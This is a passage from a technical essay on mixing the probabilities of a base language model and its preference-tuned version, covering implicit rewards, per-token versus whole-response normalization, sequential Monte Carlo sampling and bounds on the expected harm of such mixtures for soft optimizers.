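Adding references does not always improve training. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on human preferences with seven reference models from several families. They measured how often the trained model gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability per token. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, gave better results than every multi-reference method. On a general dataset, only one multi-reference method did better than single references, and the margin was small relative to the error bars. They suggest that the reference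 mainly keeps the text grammatical, while the preference data supply most of the training signal.

This is weak evidence against a geometric reference, because the experiments used MRPO's harmonic mean or a sum of separate training losses. They also used only 5,000 training examples per run and measured accuracy on preference pairs instead of the harm of sampled responses.

### The implicit reward

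The penalty-strength result seems to require that a came from KL-penalized training. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)}.$$

This implicit reward is the behaviour delta multiplied by β. Substituting it into the formula for the optimum gives b(y) · a(y)/b(y) = a(y) for any a. This identity holds even for the Vicuna and Falcon chat models in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, which were trained without a reward model, by imitating conversations with chatbots. It would also hold for a model tuned to write threats, whose implicit reward would favour threats. So the identity is no evidence that training went well or that the reward reflects anything people want.

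The original penalty β can't be inferred from two downloaded models, because multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. Setting λ = 0.5 doubles the penalty relative to the one that produced a, but its absolute strength depends on the chosen scale of the reward.

λ predicts the result of retraining only if a is close to the optimum for the reward that developers actually used. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways that tuning can fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not get close enough to the target. The implicit reward includes both kinds of error. Suppose training left one harmful response three times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be at the true optimum. The mixture raises that factor to the power λ, so interpolation shrinks it to about 1.7 at λ = 0.5, while extrapolation increases it to 9 at λ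 = 2 and 243 at λ = 5.

Many instruction-tuned models depart from the theorem's assumptions in another way. Developers first produce a supervised fine-tuned model s, then optimize for human preferences with a penalty for departing from s, not from b. If this second stage reaches its optimum, a is proportional to s(y) exp(r(y)/β), and mixing a with the original base model gives

$$b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,s(y)^{\lambda}\exp\!\big(\lambda r(y)/\beta\big).$$

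Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the penalty strength and also moves the reference halfway from s back to b. Mixing a with b therefore partly undoes both the supervised training and the preference optimization. A developer who wants to reduce only the preference optimization should mix a with s. Liu, Guo and colleagues mixed a with s, so their experiments do not test a raw base model. The two-reference result still applies to one because it holds regardless of how either model was trained.

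### How closely mixtures matched retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues trained models at several penalty strengths and compared each with the mixture at the corresponding λ. They sampled the mixtures token by token. Agreement therefore depends on both how close training came to the optimum and how well per-token sampling approximates $P_\lambda$.

The simplest test used T5-small, a language model already trained to summarize news articles. In reinforcement learning, with β = 0.1, a summary earned a reward of 0 if its length was between 40 and 50, and −1 otherwise. At the exact optimum, the odds of an acceptable length are $e^{10\lambda}$ times the odds before reinforcement learning. If 10% of summaries had an acceptable length initially, this would rise to 23% at λ = 0.1, 94% at λ = 0.5 and over 99.9% at λ = 1. In the experiment, mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards across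 the values of λ, and their summaries had similar distributions of length.

PaLM 2, a larger language model that served as judge, rated the summaries from both the mixtures and the retrained models worse as λ rose. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at an acceptable length.

A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The tuned model again had β = 0.1. The mixtures used λ = 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each of 1,000 posts, PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries, shown in random order. Mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both showed that a weaker penalty than the original would improve the summaries. Another run used a model tuned with direct preference optimization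 (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In that run, the mixtures correctly indicated that a stronger penalty would help.

Mixtures and retrained models agreed less on a measure that uses their probabilities directly. Liu, Guo and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had compared and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The results were close at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. They attribute this to the per-token approximation failing under extrapolation. Errors left over from training would also widen the gap, since the mixture multiplies them by λ on the log scale.

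For a soft optimizer, the disagreement in probabilities matters more than the similar win rates. Two models could win equally often even if one were a thousand times as likely as the other to give a rare harmful response. If the probabilities were one in a million and one in a billion, 1,000 samples from each model would almost certainly miss it.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also used a mixture to choose a penalty before retraining. The developers of Zephyr-7b had tuned it with DPO at β = 0.1. Mixtures based on it still scored close to their best on MT-Bench at λ = 0.5, so Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its ability in mathematics. The mixture identified a useful training setting, which is much easier than reproducing the retrained model's probability for every response.

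### Higher implicit reward can mean more harm

With β set to 1, the implicit reward is g(y) = log(a(y)/b(y)), and the mixture is proportional to b(y) exp(λg(y)). Differentiating its log-probability gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log P_\lambda(y) = g(y) - \mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[g].$$

A response becomes more likely as λ rises if its implicit reward is above the current average, and less likely if it is below. Averaging this effect over all responses gives

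$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[g] = \mathrm{Var}_{P_\lambda}(g) \ge 0.$$

The expected implicit reward therefore rises with λ unless the two models are identical. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) states this as the convexity of $\log Z_\lambda$, whose slope is the expected implicit reward.

Harm need not fall at the same time. In a constructed example, a harmful request has three possible outcomes. The base model rambles with probability 0.90, complies harmfully with probability 0.09 and refuses with probability 0.01. The implicit rewards for these outcomes are 0, 4 and 8, up to a constant. Tuning strongly favours refusal, but it also favours any coherent answer, including harmful compliance, over rambling.

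| λ | Rambling | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Expected implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 3.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 5.86 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 7.99 |

At λ = 0.5, harmful compliance is 3.5 times as likely as under the base model and more than twice as likely as under the tuned one. Its probability peaks at about 0.32 near λ = 0.56, where the expected implicit reward reaches 4. The harmless outcomes are rambling, which is rare under the tuned model, and refusal, which is rare under the base model. Harmful compliance is the only outcome that both models make reasonably likely, so mixing raises its probability, as it did for "You" in the lock-picking example.

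A developer can look for this pattern without sampling from the mixture. For a cost c(y), the slope of expected cost is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[c] = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_\lambda}(c, g).$$

We can estimate the slope of expected harm at λ = 0 from samples of b, and at λ = 1 from samples of a. In the example, where harm is 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise, the slopes are about +0.32 and −0.45, so expected harm must peak somewhere in between. A negative slope at both ends would not rule out a peak, because the probabilities of different harmful responses can rise and fall at different values of λ. Estimating either slope requires enough harmful samples, which may be hard to obtain from a well-tuned model.

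The peak depends on how the models are combined. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives several kinds of average as the best compromise under different measures of distance. Reversing the KL penalties, so that they measure the divergence from each reference to π, gives the ordinary average of the two models' probabilities. The probability of harmful compliance then lies between those of the two models at any weight between 0 and 1. With equal weights it is 0.114, compared with 0.315 for the geometric mean and 0.613 for the harmonic mean that MRPO uses as its reference. The harmonic mean gives the highest value because it more strongly suppresses any response that either model makes unlikely.

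## Mixing token by token versus mixing whole responses

A mixture sampled token by token has well-defined probabilities, because the probability of a response is the product of its softmax values, as with any language model. A program can compute that product exactly by running both models over the response once. Write the normalizer at step t as

$$z_t = \sum_v b(v \mid y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\,a(v \mid y_{<t})^{\lambda}.$$

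It depends on the tokens written so far. Multiplying the steps together gives the per-token mixture's probability for a whole response:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}}{\prod_t z_t}.$$

The whole-response mixture $P_\lambda$ has the same numerator but divides every response by the same number, $Z_\lambda$. The two distributions therefore differ by the factor

$$\frac{P_\lambda(y)}{p_\lambda(y)} = \frac{\prod_t z_t}{Z_\lambda},$$

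and they coincide only if the product of the $z_t$ is the same for every response. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, $z_t$ is 1 where the two models make identical predictions and smaller where they disagree. It was about 0.72 in the lock-picking example at λ = 0.5.

### An example with two choices

Suppose both models begin a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the base model writes x with probability 0.99 and y with probability 0.01, while the tuned model does the reverse. After B, the two models assign the same probabilities. At λ = 0.5, the mixtures are as follows.

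| Response | Base model | Tuned model | Per-token mixture | Whole-response mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| A, then y | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.834 |

The per-token mixture picks A half the time because both models do. After A, the scores of x and y are both √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0995, so $z_2$ is 0.199. Dividing by 0.199 raises each of them to 0.5, so the models' disagreement after A doesn't lower the probability of A. The whole-response mixture normalizes only once, over complete responses. Its scores are 0.0497 for each response that begins with A and 0.5 for B, and dividing by their sum, Z = 0.5995, gives A a probability of about 17%. If the responses that begin with A were the harmful ones, the per-token mixture would produce them three times as often.

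We can also sample the whole-response mixture one token at a time, but each token's score then needs an extra factor:

$$P_\lambda(v \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; b(v)^{1-\lambda}\,a(v)^{\lambda}\,F(y_{<t}, v).$$

F is the sum of $b^{1-\lambda}a^{\lambda}$ over every possible completion of the response after v, where b and a are the two models' probabilities for that completion. It is 0.199 after A and 1 after B. For λ between 0 and 1, F reduces the weight the mixture gives to openings that the models would continue differently. Computing F exactly requires summing over all completions, so Liu, Guo and colleagues sampled from the per-token version instead.

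### The same gap with a single model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) studies this difference more closely for a single model. It compares the power distribution, which raises the model's probability for each complete response to a power α and normalizes once, with low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the same power and normalizes at every step. The paper proves that the two are not equivalent, although people often assume they are. To weight a candidate token, the power distribution raises the probability of each possible completion to the power α and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to α.

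*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, C and D. A model starts with C 60% of the time and then writes another C with probability 0.9. After D, each token has probability 0.5. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with D 31% of the time, but the power distribution does so only 21% of the time, because no single response that starts with D is very likely. In an example from Karan and Du, the two methods favor different openings. One opening has a single completion with probability 0.40, and the other has two with probability 0.25 each. The power distribution squares the probability of each full response before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for the first opening and 0.125 for the second, so it favors the first. Low-temperature sampling squares each opening's total probability, which gives 0.16 and 0.25, so it favors the second.

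Here, a complete response is penalized for uncertainty about the continuation, just as in a mixture it is penalized for disagreement between the models. Normalizing at each step removes the penalty in both cases.

### How far apart the two mixtures can be

The KL divergence from the per-token mixture to the whole-response mixture follows from the ratio above:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda \,\|\, P_\lambda) = \log Z_\lambda - \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}\Big[\sum_t \log z_t\Big].$$

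Since $Z_\lambda$ is the average of $\prod_t z_t$ over responses from the per-token mixture, the divergence is the log of this product's average minus the average of its log. It is zero when the product is the same for every response, even if the models disagree strongly at every token, and large when the models disagree much more on some responses than on others.

In the A/B example, the divergence is about 0.30. If a response consists of 20 independent choices like this one, the divergence is 20 times as large. A response that picks B every time is then about 28,000 times as likely under the whole-response mixture as under the per-token mixture, and one that picks A every time is about 3.8 billion times less likely. Limiting a soft optimizer's density ratios to 100 relative to one of these mixtures therefore guarantees very little about its density ratios relative to the other.

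*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for top-k and top-p sampling, which discard unlikely tokens and renormalize the rest. The paper compares renormalizing at each step with renormalizing once over all complete strings. For some language models, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions grows in proportion to the maximum string length, and the two can rank a pair of strings in opposite orders.

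Normalizing once does not necessarily produce better text than normalizing at each step. Gareev and colleagues generated text with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using eight settings each of top-k and top-p. To approximate the version that normalizes once, they drew 500 strings from the per-step version and considered them in order. They decided at random whether to switch to each new string, with odds that corrected for how the strings were drawn, and kept the string they held at the end. In most settings this version scored worse on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, and its text was shorter and more repetitive.

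The formula suggests that this happens because normalizing once, instead of per step, multiplies a string's probability by the share of probability that survived pruning at each step. Each additional token usually adds another factor below 1, so short and predictable strings gain probability. A mixture with λ between 0 and 1 has the same structure, with $z_t$ in place of the surviving share, so we should expect the whole-response mixture to favour shorter responses and responses on which the two models agree.

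### When the whole-response mixture exists

$P_\lambda$ is a distribution only if $Z_\lambda$ is positive and finite. Chan and colleagues assume this for their general family of averages. For two models and λ between 0 and 1, it follows from the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted ordinary mean:

$$Z_\lambda = \sum_y b(y)^{1-\lambda}a(y)^{\lambda} \;\le\; \sum_y \big[(1-\lambda)\,b(y) + \lambda\,a(y)\big] \;\le\; 1.$$

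This is a case of Hölder's inequality. $Z_\lambda$ is positive as long as some response has positive probability under both models. Softmax guarantees this, but pruning tokens can remove that guarantee. Applying top-p to each model before mixing can leave the two models with no surviving tokens in common, in which case the per-token mixture is also undefined because $z_t$ is zero.

$Z_\lambda$ is also a measure of how different the models are. The Rényi divergence of order λ is a generalization of the KL divergence, which it approaches as λ approaches 1. Its definition is

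$$D_\lambda(a\|b) = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\sum_y a(y)^{\lambda}\,b(y)^{1-\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z_\lambda = e^{-(1-\lambda)D_\lambda(a\|b)}.$$

In the A/B example, $D_{0.5}$ is about 1.02, which gives Z = 0.60. When λ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so $Z_\lambda$ is at least 1 and may be infinite.

A model with only one ordinary token is enough to show this, because its responses differ only in their length n. Let the tuned model stop with probability 1/2 at each step and the base model with probability 3/4. Their length distributions are

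$$a(n) = \tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}, \qquad b(n) = \tfrac34\cdot 4^{-n}.$$

At λ = 2 the score of length n is $a(n)^2/b(n)$. The powers of 4 cancel, so every length scores 1/3. The sum over infinitely many lengths is therefore infinite, and there is no whole-response mixture at λ = 2.

The per-token mixture is well defined here. At each step its scores are (1/2)²/(3/4) = 1/3 for stopping and (1/2)²/(1/4) = 1 for continuing, so it stops with probability 1/4 and its responses are three tokens long on average.

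In this example, the whole-response mixture deteriorates even before λ reaches 2, where it becomes undefined. Each additional token multiplies the score by $2^{\lambda-2}$, so the average length grows from about 14 tokens at λ = 1.9 to 144 at λ = 1.99. Capping responses at 1,000 tokens would make the sum finite, but at λ = 2 all permitted lengths would be equally likely, and the average would be 500. The typical length would then depend only on the cap and not on the models.

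A bound on the density ratio is a better safeguard. If no response is more than M times as likely under the tuned model as under the base model, $Z_\lambda$ is at most $M^{\lambda-1}$. However, even if the ratio is only slightly above 1 at each token, the ratio for the whole response can grow without limit as responses get longer.

Extrapolation also makes the whole-response mixture favor disagreement between the two models instead of agreement, because for λ above 1, $z_t$ is at least 1 and grows with disagreement. In the A/B example at λ = 2, $z_t$ is about 98 after A, and the whole-response mixture picks A 99% of the time. The per-token mixture picks A half the time at every λ.

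The three-model sum can be infinite even for a small λ. If L is the large base model, the whole-response version is proportional to $L(y)\,(a(y)/b(y))^{\lambda}$, so its normalizer is the average of $(a(y)/b(y))^{\lambda}$ over responses from L. Suppose the small models have the length distributions above and L continues with probability 0.9 at each step. The small models' ratio a(n)/b(n) doubles with each token, so each extra token multiplies the score by $0.9 \times 2^{\lambda}$. Because L often writes long responses, where this ratio is large, the sum is infinite for every λ of about 0.152 or more. Bounding the ratio by M again prevents this, because the normalizer is then at most $M^{\lambda}$ for positive λ. The per-token version needs no such condition, since each of its sums covers only one vocabulary.

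### Whether generation is sure to end

The per-token mixture might have a different defect. If it isn't tight, some of its probability falls on text that never ends. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) reserves the term "language model" for tight models.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that a model is sure to stop if its probability of stopping at step t is at least f(t), whatever the text so far, and f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. A stopping probability of 1/(t + 1) meets this condition, even though it shrinks towards zero. A positive stopping probability at every step is not enough. One of their examples stops with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1), starting from t = 0, and has about a 30% chance of running forever.

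A per-token mixture of two models can run forever even if each model stops with probability 1. Let the base model stop with probability 1/2 at even steps and 16⁻ᵗ at odd steps, and let the tuned model do the opposite. Each model eventually stops with probability 1 because it has an even chance of stopping at every other step. But at λ = 0.5, the mixture's chance of stopping at step t is only about 4⁻ᵗ, because one of the two models always has a stopping probability of just 16⁻ᵗ. The mixture therefore runs forever with probability 0.73. The whole-response mixture of the same two models is a proper distribution over finite responses, because λ is between 0 and 1.

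Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, cannot behave like this. Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its input vectors are bounded, and a fixed stack of continuous layers keeps the outputs bounded however long the text becomes. The probability of the end token therefore never falls below some positive constant, so the sum of these probabilities over an endless text is infinite.

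Du and colleagues do not discuss mixtures, but the argument extends to them. Suppose that in both models the end token's logit never differs from any other token's by more than K. In the mixture it then differs by at most (|λ| + |1 − λ|)K, which is K for interpolation and 3K at λ = 2. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the chance of stopping at each step is at least

$$\frac{1}{V}\,e^{-(|\lambda|+|1-\lambda|)K}.$$

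This is positive for every λ, so a response sampled from a per-token mixture of two transformers is sure to end. The same reasoning applies to the three-model sum. The bound may be too small to matter in practice, since a large K allows extremely long responses, so developers set a maximum length and cut the text off there. If the end token is given probability 1 at that length, as in Gareev and colleagues' definition of a model with a maximum length, the probabilities of the permitted responses add up to 1.

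### A test with two prompts

Chan and colleagues got visibly different results from the two ways of mixing. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and treated the model under each prompt as a separate distribution. The product of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They multiplied the probabilities without taking the square root that a mixture at λ = 0.5 would use.

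Chan and colleagues generated 200 completions with a search guided by the per-token product, then scored each one in two ways, normalizing either at every token or once over the completed string. Normalizing at every token gave too much probability to completions like "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." This happens because "a" is a likely first token under both prompts, and normalizing at each later step hides how improbable the full phrase is.

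As a check, the same completions were also scored under a prompt that asked for the combination directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response scores and 0.090 with the per-token scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This striking difference comes from only one pair of prompts and one small model. Chan and colleagues also normalized the whole-response scores over only the 200 completions, because summing over all strings is infeasible. This shifts every log-probability by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation, but it means the test doesn't estimate the true Z. The completions also came from a per-token search, so they may omit strings that score highly only under the whole-response product. A base model and its tuned version differ in other ways than two prompts do, so there is no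 reason to expect the same correlations for them.

### Correcting the samples with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the whole-response mixture by generating several responses in parallel and keeping track of what each normalization removed. Chan and colleagues' algorithm works as follows for a two-model mixture:

1. Start M empty responses, called particles, each with weight 1.
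2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token from the per-token mixture, and multiply its weight by $z_t$.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw M new particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Give each the average weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has ended, then return one of them at random in proportion to weight.

The weights restore the factor $\prod_t z_t$ by which the two mixtures differ. Step 2 could draw tokens from another distribution if the weights were adjusted to match, but Chan and colleagues prove that the per-token mixture minimizes the variance of each weight update. They resample when the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls below 0.9M. The effective sample size is M when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all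 the weight.

With one particle (M = 1), the algorithm is ordinary per-token sampling, so in the A/B example it returns A 50% of the time. It returns A 33% of the time with two particles and 19% with ten, approaching the correct 17% as M grows. The algorithm is consistent, meaning its output distribution converges to $P_\lambda$, but with any finite number of particles it remains biased towards the per-token mixture.

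The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z_\lambda$. Without resampling this takes one line to prove, because the expected weight of a particle is

$$\sum_y p_\lambda(y)\prod_t z_t = \sum_y b(y)^{1-\lambda}a(y)^{\lambda} = Z_\lambda.$$

In the example, half the particles end with weight 0.199 and half with weight 1, so the average weight is 0.5995. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows that the estimate stays unbiased with resampling by treating the whole procedure, including the resampling choices, as a single random draw. Its logarithm, however, is too low on average, because the log of an average exceeds the average of the logs.

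Even an unbiased estimator gives misleading results when $Z_\lambda$ is infinite. In the length example at λ = 2, a response of n tokens gets weight $(4/3)^{n+1}$. Any run with finitely many particles returns a finite average weight, but that average tends to keep rising as more particles are added and longer responses turn up. A developer who extrapolates should check that $Z_\lambda$ is finite before trusting the output.

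#### What the correction costs and gains

Chan and colleagues measured running times, in seconds per response, on a task that asked for data in a specified format. The mixtures combined one model under two prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no mixing | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Per-token mixture | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
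| 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Running ten particles took only a little over twice as long as the per-token mixture, because the program can process particles in parallel. Mixing over bytes, which is necessary when the models have different vocabularies, took between 76 and 155 seconds with ten particles.

The gains from additional particles levelled off early. Chan and colleagues judged the quality of the approximation by the average log of the estimated Z, which rises as the samples get closer to the target. It stopped improving noticeably somewhere between 10 and 25 particles. For the product of two prompts, accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and was stable beyond ten. On a word-sorting task with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, per-token mixing was 26.2% accurate and ten particles raised this to 28.5%, though the error ranges overlap. A separate test of resampling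 thresholds combined prompts by taking the lower of their two probabilities. Never resampling gave almost the same accuracy as resampling, so most of the gain at this scale seems to come from weighting the particles.

These tasks had short answers that a program could mark as right or wrong, and all the models were instruction-tuned. Longer responses are harder because the particles' weights become more unequal. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed without resampling grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the distribution that generates the samples. By that rule, a response with 20 independent A/B choices would need very roughly 130 particles, and one with 50 would need about 200,000. Resampling during generation is supposed to prevent this by concentrating on promising particles, but it also makes the particles less varied.

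In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that this loss of variety was severe for power distributions. They examined *Power-SMC* (2026), which applies the same kind of weighting to a single model. With α = 4 and 64 particles, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the 64 particles shared only six distinct beginnings. The samples barely changed with α, so the method was mostly searching for likely text. A simpler method that periodically kept and copied the most likely partial responses achieved most of the gains in accuracy.

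A mixture with λ between 0 and 1 should degrade more slowly because its weights change only where the two models disagree, whereas a power of 4 changes them wherever the model is uncertain. The size of this difference is an open question for base and tuned models, but the effective sample size is easy to record during a run.

Training a model to match the target distribution can replace the sampler. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards the power distribution, starting from low-temperature sampling so that the added parameters had to learn only the missing lookahead factor. The same design would suit a mixture, with the per-token version as the starting point and log F as the correction to learn. The objective does not require Z, for the same reason that the two-reference penalty does not. In Talwar and colleagues' experiments, the trained model matched its target far better than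 the samplers had, but the accuracy gains were noisy and varied by model and task.

If a soft optimizer samples with sequential Monte Carlo, its reference distribution is the distribution of the sampler's output. With ten particles, this is neither $p_\lambda$ nor $P_\lambda$, and there is no simple formula for the probability of a given response. The best-of-N bound still applies, but its expected cost must be computed under the sampler's actual output distribution. The N candidates need to come from N separate runs, because particles from one run often share their opening tokens, so ten of them can amount to far fewer than ten independent draws.

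## Bounds on expected harm under a mixture

A quantilizer can use samples from the reference without knowing their probabilities. Applying the 1/q bound also requires an upper limit on the reference's expected harm. A developer who has tested a mixture directly can therefore treat it as a black box. To extend test results from the base model or the tuned model to an untested mixture, the developer needs the probabilities.

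### Carrying cost limits over to the mixture

Let $C_b$ and $C_a$ be the expected costs of the two models' responses to a prompt. The bound below comes straight from the definition of the mixture, not from a published theorem, and holds for λ between 0 and 1. It uses the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted ordinary mean. For every response y,

$$\left(\frac{b(y)\,c(y)}{C_b}\right)^{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{a(y)\,c(y)}{C_a}\right)^{\lambda} \le (1-\lambda)\,\frac{b(y)\,c(y)}{C_b}+\lambda\,\frac{a(y)\,c(y)}{C_a}.$$

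Summed over all responses, the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side becomes the sum of $b(y)^{1-\lambda}a(y)^{\lambda}c(y)$, divided by $C_b^{1-\lambda}C_a^{\lambda}$. Dividing that sum by the normalizer $Z_\lambda$ gives the expected cost of the whole-response mixture, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[c] \;\le\; \frac{C_b^{1-\lambda}\,C_a^{\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}.$$

The per-token mixture divides each response's score by its own product of $z_t$. Its bound therefore has the smallest product for any harmful response in place of $Z_\lambda$:

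$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[c] \;\le\; \frac{C_b^{1-\lambda}\,C_a^{\lambda}}{\min_{y:\,c(y)>0}\prod_t z_t}.$$

If responses can be arbitrarily long, there may be no positive minimum, so this version usually needs a length limit. Both bounds apply to a single prompt. They also hold for harm averaged over many prompts if the denominator is set to its smallest value across those prompts.

Suppose the base model has an expected cost of 0.01, the tuned model has 0.00001, and λ = 0.5. The numerator is then about 0.0003, so the bound is good if the denominator is close to 1. But if $z_t$ averages 0.95 on every response, 200 tokens give a product of 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035, and the bound is about 9, which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1. The bound passes the base model's own cost of 0.01 after about 67 tokens and passes 1 after about 157. If the models agree more closely and $z_t$ averages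 0.99, the bound is 0.0024 after 200 tokens.

The bound is also never lower than the safer model's expected harm, whatever the length, because $Z_\lambda$ is at most 1. It can therefore show that a mixture has lower expected harm than the base model, but not lower than the tuned model.

The bound is loose for long responses because it ignores how much the models disagree about harmful ones. Write

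$$Z_{\text{harm}}=\sum_y\left(\frac{b(y)\,c(y)}{C_b}\right)^{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{a(y)\,c(y)}{C_a}\right)^{\lambda}$$

for the left-hand side of the first inequality, summed over responses. It is 1 if the two models spread their harm over responses in the same proportions, and close to 0 if they are harmful in different ways. The expected cost is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[c]=C_b^{1-\lambda}\,C_a^{\lambda}\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{harm}}}{Z_\lambda},$$

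and the bound replaces $Z_{\text{harm}}$ with 1. Long harmful responses give the models as many chances to disagree as long harmless ones do. If both sums shrink at the same rate, the true cost in the example is about 0.0003 at any length. It is much higher if the models agree on harmful responses and disagree on everything else. Two cost measurements can't tell these cases apart.

### Harm in the A/B example

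In the earlier A/B example, both models choose A or B with equal probability but assign very different probabilities to x and y after A. The table gives the probability of harm at λ = 0.5 under two assumptions about which response is harmful. It also includes a simpler method, which picks one of the two models at random to generate the whole response.

| Harmful response | Base model | Tuned model | One model at random | Per-token mixture | Whole-response mixture |
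|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.834 |

When x after A is harmful, tuning nearly eliminates the harm, but the per-token mixture restores it to 0.25. The whole-response mixture reduces it to a third of that, which is still almost 17 times the tuned model's rate. When B is harmful, the whole-response mixture's penalty on disagreement raises harm from 0.5 to 0.834.

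The transfer bound gives these same figures for both mixtures. It is exact whenever there is a single harmful response, so no tighter bound can follow from $C_b$, $C_a$ and $Z$ alone.

### Picking one model at random

If we instead pick one of the two models at random for each response, choosing a with probability λ, response y has probability (1 − λ)b(y) + λa(y). The expected harm is then exactly (1 − λ)$C_b$ + λ$C_a$, with no normalizer and no dependence on length. In the example with expected harms of 0.01 and 0.00001, this is about 0.005 at λ = 0.5. This method also runs only one model per response, which takes half the computation of mixing logits.

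The mixture also guarantees coverage, because every response stays at least 1 − λ times as likely as under the base model. Finding a good response therefore takes at most 1/(1 − λ) times as many draws on average as it does with the base model. At λ = 0.5 this bound is 2. Lowering the expected harm to 0.0001 requires λ ≈ 0.991, which raises the bound to about 111.

Random choice doesn't improve the trade-off for any single task, however. What matters to a quantilizer that must solve a task is expected cost divided by the probability of a solution. If the models solve the task with probabilities $S_b$ and $S_a$, random choice has a ratio of

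$$\frac{(1-\lambda)C_b+\lambda C_a}{(1-\lambda)S_b+\lambda S_a},$$

which always lies between $C_b/S_b$ and $C_a/S_a$. One of the two models alone would do at least as well. Random choice is still useful as a hedge when nobody knows which model that is.

The whole-response mixture can do better than both. Its normalizer cancels in the ratio, which becomes

$$\left(\frac{C_b}{S_b}\right)^{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{C_a}{S_a}\right)^{\lambda}\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{harm}}}{Z_{\text{sol}}},$$

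where $Z_{\text{sol}}$ measures the models' agreement on solutions in the same way that $Z_{\text{harm}}$ measures it on harm. The mixture has the advantage when the models agree on what a good response looks like but are harmful in different ways.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives an extreme case in which two models each reproduce a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Choosing one of the models at random returns a memorized text half the time. The whole-response mixture at λ = 0.5 never returns one, because each memorized text has zero probability under one of the models. The relative probabilities of all other responses stay the same.

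A base model and its tuned version are less likely to fit this pattern. The tuned model started as the base model, so the base model probably also gives the harmful responses that remain after tuning. Mixing is more likely to remove harm that tuning introduced.

Chan and colleagues found that multiplying the models' probabilities was consistently more accurate than averaging them across their text-generation tasks. They describe products as consensus-seeking and averages as coverage-seeking, since an average keeps any response that either model makes likely. They used tasks with right answers and did not measure harm.

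### Taking the smaller of the two probabilities

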